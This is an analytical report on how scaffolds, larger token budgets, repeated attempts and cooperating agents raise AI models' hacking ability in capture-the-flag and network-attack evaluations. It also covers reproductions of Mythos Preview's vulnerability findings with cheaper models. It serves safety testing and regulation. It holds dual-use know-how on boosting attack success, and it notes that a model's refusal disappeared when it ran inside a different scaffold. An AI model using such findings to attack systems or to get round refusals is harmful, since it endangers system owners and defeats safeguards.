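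They used InterCode CTF, the set of problems for high-school students. Ten of the 100 problems did not work, and the attacker could practise on another 54, which left 36 for the test. Their counts of failed tasks give these averages:

| What the attacker changes | Weights | Tasks solved, out of 36 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one attempt of up to 20 rounds) | Same | 19.8 | 55% |
| Up to 30 rounds | Same | 20.9 | 58% |
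| The scaffold, after two redesigns by the model | Same | 22.8 | 63% |
| Ten attempts | Same | 29.0 | 81% |
| Ten attempts, with rewritten instructions | Same | 29.3 | 81% |
| Fine-tuning on 33 successful runs | New | 19.2 | 53% |

The headline result is that a small budget improves the agent by "more than 40%". This gain is relative to Wei and colleagues' baseline, a slightly higher average of 58% for the unchanged agent. The improved agent's 81% is 1.4 times that, a gain of about 23 percentage points.

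Most of the gain came from repeated attempts, which depend more on budget than on scaffold design. The redesigned scaffold on its own solved three more tasks, a gain of 8 points, largely by preventing formatting failures. The original agent failed about three tasks per run because its scaffold could not read the model's badly formatted output, and the redesigned one lost none that way. Rewriting the instructions between attempts helped slightly more than simply trying again. This advantage peaked at just under one task after five attempts and fell to 0.3 of a task after ten.

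The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that a briefly fine-tuned model beat the original regardless of the number of attempts, but their count of failures in a single run shows no improvement. The whole fine-tuning process also took 7.1 of the 8 hours in the budget. With so small a budget, an attacker does better by leaving the weights unchanged.

The problems were easy and the model was mid-sized, and an attacker gets the full gain only when able to start afresh and tell when an attempt has worked. Cheap changes can help a model that is already close to solving a problem, but this one rarely was on Cybench's 40 professional-level problems. The same agent solved only about 2.6 of them per run. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 increased its average on them from 2.0 to 2.5.

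### When the scaffold supplies the skill

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gain. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether language models could attack whole networks, where an intruder has to move from machine to machine. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each and ran Claude Sonnet 4 in two scaffolds. In the simpler one, the model wrote each command itself, with instructions the team had prepared with an expert. In the other, also called Incalmo, the model only picks broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out using a library of known exploits. Other programs keep a record of the network so that the model's memory does not fill up with details.

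Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the system obtained at least one valuable file or machine in any of five attempts. By that standard, Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 networks with the simpler scaffold and 37 with Incalmo. With Incalmo, it succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks, though it obtained everything of value in only 9. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

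The comparison holds the model fixed, as it should, but Incalmo brings working exploits as well as better organisation. Singer and colleagues took the system apart to see which pieces mattered:

- Without the broad tasks, all ten models they tried failed in all ten networks, even though the models could still choose from 19 smaller ready-made actions and consult the records.
- Without access to the records, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks out of ten.
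- When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to do the work of all the conventional programs itself, it failed in all three networks tested. When it replaced only the program for moving between machines, it succeeded in all three.
- The choice of model made less difference. Each of the ten, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded in 6 to 9 of the ten networks.

Much of the hacking skill thus came from ordinary software that people had written in advance, but that software still needed a competent planner. Caldera, an established attack tool with a library of more than 1,000 actions and no language model, made almost no progress in the ten networks where the team tried it. A release test of Sonnet 4 with a plain command line would not have shown what the model could do with Incalmo. But a test with Incalmo would assess its library of exploits along with the model.

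The networks contained only known flaws and had no defenders. Anthropic, which helped with the research, noted that the team had built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need other tools to threaten real networks. Singer and colleagues also tried open-weight models but got meaningful results only with closed ones. Even with the scaffold that had helped a small closed model so much, the open models of the time did not follow instructions reliably. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since, so the test needs repeating.

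A newer model can do some of the scaffold's work itself. In January 2026, Anthropic compared two of its models on a simulation of the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in which intruders used a published flaw to reach databases of personal information. With standard tools alone, Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding its targets. With the Incalmo scaffold, it took the data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5, three releases later, recognised the flaw and wrote its own exploit with standard tools, but it succeeded in only 2 of 5 trials. On five of the nine networks tested, it still could not make meaningful progress without Incalmo. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted Anthropic's findings and wrote that models were improving at this faster than he had expected.

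### Long jobs on a live network

Incalmo accounted for 34 extra networks in the simulator its makers designed, but it did badly when another team tested it on a real network they had not planned for. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested several scaffolds and ten human professionals on a university's live computer-science network of about 8,000 machines. Incalmo, now using the newer GPT-5, found nothing. It stalled during its first look around the network, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid plan of tasks.

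The team, led from Stanford University, had built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervising agent splits up the work and starts other agents, up to eight at once in this trial, with instructions written for each job. A separate component checks findings before the system submits them. ARTEMIS can run for many hours because it works in sessions, summarising its progress and clearing the model's memory before starting the next one.

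Each valid finding earned points for its severity, from 1 for a minor note to 8 for a critical flaw, and for its technical difficulty. Findings that the participant had confirmed but not exploited earned fewer points. Three of the systems used GPT-5 throughout and differed only in scaffold:

- ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and beat five of the ten professionals.
- Codex, OpenAI's general programming tool, scored 38.6 and beat two.
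- CyAgent, the plain loop from Cybench, scored 19.4 and beat none.

With the weights fixed, the best of these scaffolds scored 2.7 times as much as the worst. ARTEMIS produced about six valid findings and each of the others four, but it gained most of its lead by finding flaws that were more serious or harder to exploit. Persistence probably helped, because Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of its work, while Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. The experiment can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of more time, because ARTEMIS is partly meant to keep the model working.

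A second version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2, behind only one of the professionals. It used a mixture of models from several companies, so its score is weak evidence of what the scaffold alone adds. The trial also showed that a scaffold can affect whether a model refuses a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, produced nothing because its model refused, but the same model worked inside ARTEMIS. A refusal in one scaffold therefore does not show that the model will refuse in another.

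Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for statistical tests. The university's IT staff also knew about the trial and let through actions they would normally have blocked. But the target was real and its owners maintained it to ordinary standards, so the trial is some of the best evidence that a scaffold can matter on long, messy jobs.

### Agents that work together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tests a different change, letting many copies of one model cooperate. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could write to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. Anthropic compared this with its usual method, in which separate agents each search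 an assigned part of the code.

The separate agents found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens. The cooperating agents found 266 and used 27 million. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, an article for the news site CyberScoop, gives these totals, which suggest a nearly thirteenfold gain. Adjusted for tokens, the gain is about threefold:

- Separate agents: 21 ÷ 6.5 = 3.2 flaws per million tokens.
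- Cooperating agents: 266 ÷ 27 = 9.9 flaws per million tokens.

Even that comparison overstates the benefit of cooperation. The separate agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, while the cooperating agents could look anywhere and found about half of their flaws elsewhere. Excluding those leaves about 133, or 4.9 per million tokens if the count includes tokens spent outside the core directories. Anthropic itself calls the two methods "comparable" within the core directories. Chance may explain part of the remaining difference, since the separate agents found so few flaws. The comparison also doesn't show how the separate agents would have done with 27 million tokens and permission to search anywhere.

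Cooperation did change what the agents found. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, so the cooperating agents' larger search missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents had found. The cooperating agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such methods will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. A defender could sensibly use both kinds of search now. The study is weak evidence that cooperation makes a model more dangerous, because it measured how well the agents found flaws, not how well they could exploit them.

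### Where a better scaffold added little

Some of the contrary evidence comes from ARTEMIS itself. When Lin and colleagues ran it on Cybench with GPT-5, it solved 48.6% of the problems, compared with 45.9% for CyAgent, a difference they attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS helps a model plan and carry out work in a complicated setting, but doesn't add to its knowledge of security. A Cybench problem involves a single machine and a clear goal, so a supervisor has little to organise.

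METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, found an equally small gain from better scaffolds in a comparison on software tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Some readers suspected that METR was underrating models by using its own general scaffolds instead of the specialised programming tools that companies sell.

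METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests that suspicion. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a plain act-and-observe loop. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, METR's own more elaborate scaffold, in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. METR then resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold won. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost a tie, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. The second result favors Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

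METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to 32 million, which barely changed the result. It acknowledged that its versions of the two tools were still rough and that a GPT-5 model specially trained for Codex might do better, but it doubted that the time horizon would more than double. The companies also design these tools for people who check in during the work. METR's tests were fully automatic, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user.

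This result is compatible with the large gains elsewhere, because METR compared good scaffolds with each other. ReAct already lets a model use tools and correct its mistakes, and these account for much of the jump in Project Naptime's scores. Once a model has those abilities, a more polished general scaffold seems to add little on software tasks the model can do alone. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so a tester who uses one scaffold for every model may still underrate some of them.

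Outside cybersecurity, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. It told some groups to form teams, gave others set roles, and put others under a chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model affected how the agents worked together more than the instructions did. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code and left most of them unfinished, while newer models completed most of theirs. This is a modest counterexample, because instructions are only one part of a scaffold, but it shows that a plausible improvement can achieve little when the model can't do the job well.

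### A better scaffold or the next model

Whether a scaffold adds more than the next generation of models depends on the task. Four tests allow at least a rough comparison:

| Test | Same model, different scaffold | Same scaffold, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-5, CyAgent to ARTEMIS: 45.9% to 48.6% | CyAgent, Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5: 35% to 55% |
| Live university network (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-5, CyAgent to ARTEMIS: 19.4 to 53.2 points | CyAgent, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4: 19.4 and 23.6 points; ARTEMIS, GPT-5 and a mixture of models: 53.2 and 95.2 points |
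| Simulated networks (Singer and colleagues) | Sonnet 4, simple scaffold to Incalmo: 3 to 37 of 40 networks | Incalmo, ten models: 6 to 9 of 10 networks |
| Flaws in 15 projects (Anthropic) | Mythos Preview, separate to cooperating agents: 3.2 to 9.9 per million tokens, but similar in core code | Cooperating agents, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview: 41 and 266 flaws |

On Cybench, moving to the next model raised scores far more than improving the scaffold did. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 also stayed ahead of all earlier models when each had 10 or 30 tries at a problem, so its lead didn't depend on luck in a single attempt. Not every new version brings such a gain, as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 both scored 38% in CyAgent.

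Johnson reports another large improvement between models, in tests by XBOW, a company that builds automated hacking tools. GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws in the tests, and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 also did better without access to a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it. Source code is a major advantage that a tester can give a model from outside, although it is not a scaffold.

The results on the simulated networks are clear evidence that a better scaffold helps. On a long job across many machines, a scaffold can help a model keep track of what it has learned, return to unfinished leads and avoid wasting hours on a dead end. The results on the university network are less clear. With GPT-5 in both, ARTEMIS beat CyAgent by about 34 points, but the version of ARTEMIS with a mixture of models beat the GPT-5 version by 42, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the strength of the models.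 ARTEMIS also had more working time than its rivals, and Incalmo came with ready-made exploits. A scaffold's advantage may not last either, since in the Equifax simulation Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes do without the help that Sonnet 3.5 had needed.

This makes a single safety buffer hard to justify. A margin of about one model generation would probably cover new general-purpose scaffolds on short problems. It might not cover a specialised scaffold for attacking networks, and no one could have predicted the size of that gain from Cybench scores. If testers can afford only a few retests of older models, they would learn more from long attacks in specialised scaffolds than from more capture-the-flag problems.

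A fairly simple experiment would settle much of this. Take an open-weight model M₁ and its successor M₂, with a scaffold A from the time of M₁'s release and the best scaffold available now, B. Write S(M, A) for the score of model M in scaffold A. With the same tasks and token budget throughout, the two quantities to compare are:

- the scaffold gain, S(M₁, B) − S(M₁, A)
- the generation step, S(M₂, A) − S(M₁, A)

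The fourth combination, S(M₂, B), would show whether the newer model gains more from the better scaffold. If it does, frontier models pull further ahead as scaffolds improve, and Heim and Koessler's claim about rank becomes stronger. If the older model gains more, the gap narrows. Open-weight models suit this test because anyone can confirm that the weights have not changed. The testers should also run scaffold B with a simple script in place of the model, to measure how much the ready-made tools achieve without one, and include at least one network that the scaffold's builders have never seen, given what happened to Incalmo at the university.

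A government institute or a university group could afford this experiment. Singer and colleagues put a single trial at no more than $15 and 75 minutes. Testing three models in three scaffolds, with five attempts at each of the 40 simulated networks, would take 1,800 trials. These would cost at most $27,000 and take at most about 94 days if run one at a time.

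## How much longer and repeated runs add

A tester who caps the token budget can miss successes that a more patient user would get. If a run needs 12 million tokens to succeed and the tester stops it at 10 million, it counts as a failure, even though an attacker who pays for the other 2 million tokens would succeed.

McFadyen and colleagues describe this with a curve. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens that run i uses before it succeeds. Out of N runs, the share that succeed within a budget of t tokens is

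S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) ÷ N

Runs that never succeed count only towards N. S(t) never falls as t grows, so a score from a capped test is a lower bound on what the same model and scaffold can do. How far the score falls short depends on how steeply S(t) is still rising at the cap.

### Budgets of 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, each tried much larger budgets than usual on a set of private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Models released before November 2025 and models released during that month both did better with larger budgets. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million, four times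 AISI's standard cap, would have recorded those tasks as too hard.

The long runs were cheap. AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for its easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the hard ones and close to $100 for a few. Testing is expensive mainly because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each, whereas an attacker may care about only one target.

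Newer models gained more from long runs than older ones did. This weakens the concern about older models, since longer runs add least to the models that testers have stopped watching. AISI attributes the difference to earlier models losing track of what they had done and recovering badly from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly prolonged their failures. McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern in ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, which AISI had tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain from each tenfold increase in budget was 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. But all ten models, including the oldest, OpenAI's o3, were still improving at 50 million tokens.

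AISI could not say precisely how much of the effect came from the scaffold, and it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely. The effect also varies by subject. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from about 16 million to 30 million and gained only 0.3 percentage points. On research-level mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points. AISI suspects that gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as it often can in hacking.

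### What each doubling buys

On AISI's tasks, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates the stakes with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. These are invented figures, but they are useful for seeing how logarithmic returns work:

- The budget grows by a factor of 50 ÷ 2 = 25, which is about 4.6 doublings (log₂ 25).
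- The success rate grows by 30 − 5 = 25 points, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

The same line, extended backwards, reaches zero at about 1 million tokens, so a test with that cap would probably have recorded no successes. It would take another 3.7 doublings, to roughly 660 million tokens, for the line to reach 50%. A patient user can therefore keep improving the odds, but each further gain takes far more tokens than the last, and a real curve may flatten before it reaches 50%.

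Falling prices have the same effect as a larger budget. If tokens become 90% cheaper, the same money buys ten times as many, which is 3.3 doublings, or about 18 points in the illustration. This gain requires no change to the model or its scaffold, and a test at release can't measure it unless the testers used far more tokens than users could then afford.

### A bigger budget or a newer model

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from March 2026, is the best public comparison of the gains from larger token budgets with the gains from newer models. It covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number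 of steps completed on The Last Ones rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest.

In proportion, then, newer models added much more than a tenfold budget did. The comparison looks different in steps. The table below assumes that each model got the full 59%, which is generous because that was the largest gain AISI saw:

| Model | Average steps at 10 million tokens | Steps at 100 million, assuming a 59% gain |
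|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 | 15.6 |

GPT-4o would gain one step from a tenfold increase in budget. At that rate, it would need about eight tenfold increases, or a hundred million times the budget, to match what Opus 4.6 did with 10 million tokens, and nobody will pay for that. For Opus 4.6, the same percentage gain is worth almost six steps, compared with the eight that separate the two models in the middle column. If regulators can rerun only a few models with larger budgets, they should start with those that were recently at the frontier and leave the oldest until last.

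The best run completed only 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven and never completed more than three. AISI saw no plateau as budgets grew, but McFadyen and colleagues, who looked at five models on The Last Ones, found that two levelled off below 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off at a much higher level.

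Whether spending more on an older model can make it match a newer one depends on how the newer one is better. In a review of ways to measure AI agents, METR (2026) describes two possibilities. The newer model might do the same things for less money, so that s_new(x) = s_old(kx), where s is the score and x is the amount spent. Anyone with the older model could then match the newer one by spending k times as much. Or the newer model might do things the older one could hardly do at any price. METR sees some reason to believe the second is typical, and cites McFadyen and colleagues, who attribute most of the progress between generations to models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

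Newer models were also more efficient, at least at hacking. McFadyen and colleagues' regression implies that, on the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a task of average difficulty. A user of the older model could close that part of the gap by paying for more tokens.

According to *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, the best model generally available eight months earlier ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding a critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. A newer model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. This is only one flaw, and Xint sells a product that looks for such flaws, but the example shows that a large budget may achieve little with a weaker model.

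A less advanced model may still cross a fixed danger threshold if it is given more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a task takes a skilled human, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that models can complete 80% of the time under caps of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger cap raised that length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 at the frontier.

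The frontier model gained far more hours, which widened its lead. But if a regulator had set a threshold at three-hour tasks, both models would have passed as safe at the smaller cap and crossed the threshold at the larger one.

### Many short runs instead of one long one

For the price of one 50-million-token run, a user could have 25 runs of 2 million tokens each. In AISI's illustration, if each short run has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72% (1 − 0.95²⁵), compared with 30% for the single long run. But the 5% could instead be an average over tasks, with the model always solving one task in twenty and never solving the others. Repetition would then add nothing. Real results will mostly fall between these extremes, and readers can't tell where from a published average.

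Some tasks need a long run. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so starting over every 2 million tokens would not have worked.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the trade-off by splitting a fixed budget into ten shorter runs and counting a success if any run worked. On a set of expert-knowledge questions, this raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks are closer to hacking, the score rose only from 66% to 72%. They did not run this experiment on cyber tasks.

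Newer models generally gained less from the split than older ones, though they gained more from long runs. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly weak model, also gained far more from ten attempts than from longer ones. An attacker with an older model would probably do better to repeat short runs than to extend one, provided the target allows repeated attempts. Tests that give an old model one long attempt could miss the gain from repetition.

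### What a success costs

A 1% success rate is less reassuring when each attempt is cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, this is c ÷ p.

Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. In a challenge about misused cryptography, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so a success cost $3.81 ÷ 0.017, or about $224, on average. In another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a published flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as "practically solved".

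These figures are averages, and an unlucky attacker would spend more. If runs are independent and each has a 1.7% chance of success, $224 buys about 59 runs and a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about 175 runs and costs $667. Many criminals could afford that, but they would also need a target that doesn't notice or react to up to 174 failures. Irregular says the measure suits attackers who try many ordinary targets. It says the measure is much less suited to a state agency attacking one well-guarded system, where a single failed attempt may close off access.

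The cost per success also depends on the cap at which runs are stopped. When the cap is very low, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. Raising the cap lowers the cost per success until most of the extra money goes on runs that have already gone wrong, after which the cost rises again. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on their difficult tasks. An attacker who can start afresh would set the cap near the point where the cost per success is lowest, but a tester who wants to know the hardest thing a model can do has to set it higher.

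Which model performs best can depend on how much is spent running it. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) compares a range of models tested between January and July. As XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* explains, the benchmark uses versions of real open-source applications in which XBOW once found flaws, and tests whether a model can find and exploit those flaws again. In XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle*, xAI's mid-priced Grok 4.5 solved about 75% of the benchmark at around $1, against about 65% for its nearest rivals, and kept its lead up to about $10. GPT-5.5 edged ahead only at higher spending. Grok used about as many tokens as GPT-5.5, so most of its advantage came from cheaper tokens.

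Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that cheaper models given more time "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". This supports the case for watching models below the frontier, but it is poor evidence about old ones, because Grok 4.5 had come out the day before XBOW published its result. Ziegler also said that the approach had not worked six months earlier, because an open model on a long, complex task "would just get lost", so the extra time became worthwhile only once cheap models improved. XBOW sells automated security testing, so it benefits if people believe attacks are getting cheaper, though it acknowledges that Mythos Preview remained stronger in its tests.

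*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tests the effect of budget alone more cleanly, by scoring one set of Cybench runs by an open-weight model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, under two spending caps. The model solved 76.1% of problems at $0.80 per problem and 86.4% at $2.10. The paper also tested models on a defender's task, investigating past break-ins using security logs. On that task, doubling the same model's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Extra budget may therefore help attackers more than it helps defenders investigate a past break-in, although defenders who search for flaws should benefit too.

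A low cost per success can also mislead when it is reported without the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved problem in Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench results, at $0.42, but it solved the equivalent of fewer than four of the 39 problems. It refused 106 of 117 attempts, and those refusals cost almost nothing.

### What a release test should say about its budget

McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results, such as system cards and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no cap on cost. A report on a release test should state both, along with any limit on turns or time, the number of attempts, and whether the model could try again after learning that an answer was wrong. Both are needed because a cost cap goes out of date as prices fall, and a token budget doesn't show the cost when prices differ so much between models.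 According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5.5's runs on ExploitBench cost about a twelfth as much as those of Mythos Preview.

The report should also show whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope over the last doubling:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap ÷ 2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and anything below 1 is treated as nearly flat. In AISI's illustration, it would be about 18, which clearly shows that the tester stopped too soon.

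Irregular wants testers who report an unsolved task to say how much they spent before giving up, since a failure after spending $2 is much weaker evidence of a model's limits than one after spending $10,000. The number of attempts also matters, because even ten failures in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). At that rate, with runs at $10 each, a success would cost only about $39 on average.

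Rerunning older models at current budgets would be affordable. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, at the average of $10 per attempt from the study with Irregular. Developers would have to keep older closed models available for this. Testers should include some batches of short runs, for the reason given above.

The most useful result would be a curve showing how each old model's performance changes with its token budget. AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, could reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If a rerun with 50 million tokens raised that figure to several hours, the original estimate could not be used to decide what safeguards the model needs now. If performance levelled off early, as Sonnet 4.5's did on The Last Ones, testers could stop buying tokens for that model until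 someone builds a better scaffold.

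## Whether older and open models can find what Claude Mythos Preview found

When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking skill, it described a few of the flaws the model had found. The oldest, according to Anthropic, was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, for which Mythos Preview built a working exploit. Both had been fixed, so outsiders could test whether other models would find the same flaws in the old code. These attempts are the most direct public test of whether older models already had an ability that a developer had restricted.

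Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, but Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* notes that over 99% of them were still undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check whether older models would have found those too.

### Small models given the right code

Fort, of the security company AISLE, made the first attempt within days. For each flaw, he extracted the function that contained it, added some context, and asked each model in a single message whether the code had security problems. The models had no tools and could not see the rest of the program. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from 2025 that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

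The models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw, which is subtler. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger open-weight model from the same family, explained it in full, though the open-weight Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code robust.

After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran each of six models three times on the old code and three times on the corrected code. They flagged the old code in all 18 runs and the corrected code in 12 of 18, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

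These models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to flag flawed code as sound code (18/18 ÷ 12/18). If one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw and the models behave everywhere as they did here, a function they flag has about a 0.15% chance of being flawed, barely more than the 0.1% for a function picked at random. The true figure is probably higher, because a freshly repaired function looks more like a flawed one than most code does. Even so, a perfect detection score is little evidence that a model's warnings are useful unless false alarms are also counted.

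Fort also asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw. Their plans looked plausible, but he did not run them, and no model found the method Mythos Preview had used to solve the hardest step. He did not test whether the models could locate the flaw in a codebase of millions of lines or build a working exploit, and he said his results did not show that they could.

### The same flaws in a whole file

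Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Three of the models were closed, and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source. Each model had eight tries at each flaw, and none of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding.

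Semgrep then narrowed the task to the function with the flaw, much as Fort had. The table counts the runs, out of eight, in which a model gave the right function as its main finding and explained part of the mechanism (for OpenBSD, at least two of its three parts):

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
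| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

DeepSeek R1 is harder to score, because it tended to describe the OpenBSD flaw correctly and then conclude that the code was safe.

Semgrep marked strictly, requiring one particular detail for full marks on FreeBSD, so no model got full marks even when shown only the right function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still identified the flaw and part of its mechanism in all 16 of those runs, and a FreeBSD maintainer reading such a report would probably have investigated. When given the whole file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after proposing a different flaw.

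The AISLE and Semgrep results are consistent. A model that missed a flaw among thousands of lines of code could often explain it when given only the function that contained it, so most of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look. In both tests, the person who isolated the function already knew it contained the flaw, which gave the model a large hint.

However, a program can split up code without anyone knowing where the flaw is, by giving a model every function or file in turn. But the model must then judge every piece, and most are sound, so a model that often raises false alarms will produce far more of them than anyone can check.

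### Scanning every file with a cheap model

Fort, in *System Over Model*, tried this approach with a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. It sends each file to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. The model then uses the briefing to look for flaws. It reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds, and can search the rest of the code for text that supports or refutes it. The model never runs code or chooses which file to read next.

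Six models detected the FreeBSD flaw in its 1,653-line file in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the corrected file in 1 of 18. For the three models that were also in Fort's earlier check, the scanner reduced false alarms on the corrected code from 4 of 9 runs to 1 of 9, but detections on the flawed code fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9. That is a good tradeoff for anyone scanning a lot of code, and it required no change to the models' weights. But Fort counted only false alarms about this one flaw, and the scanner may have raised other false alarms in the same file.

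He then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of findings. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with help from AI coding assistants, and several were real. One was a 26-year-old memory flaw in networking code, whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. The model fees for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs came to under $100. Fort's time and the coding assistants, which may have been much stronger models, were also an important part of the system.

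He reports no success with the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. He also expects the scanner would miss many of the flaws AISLE's full system has found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

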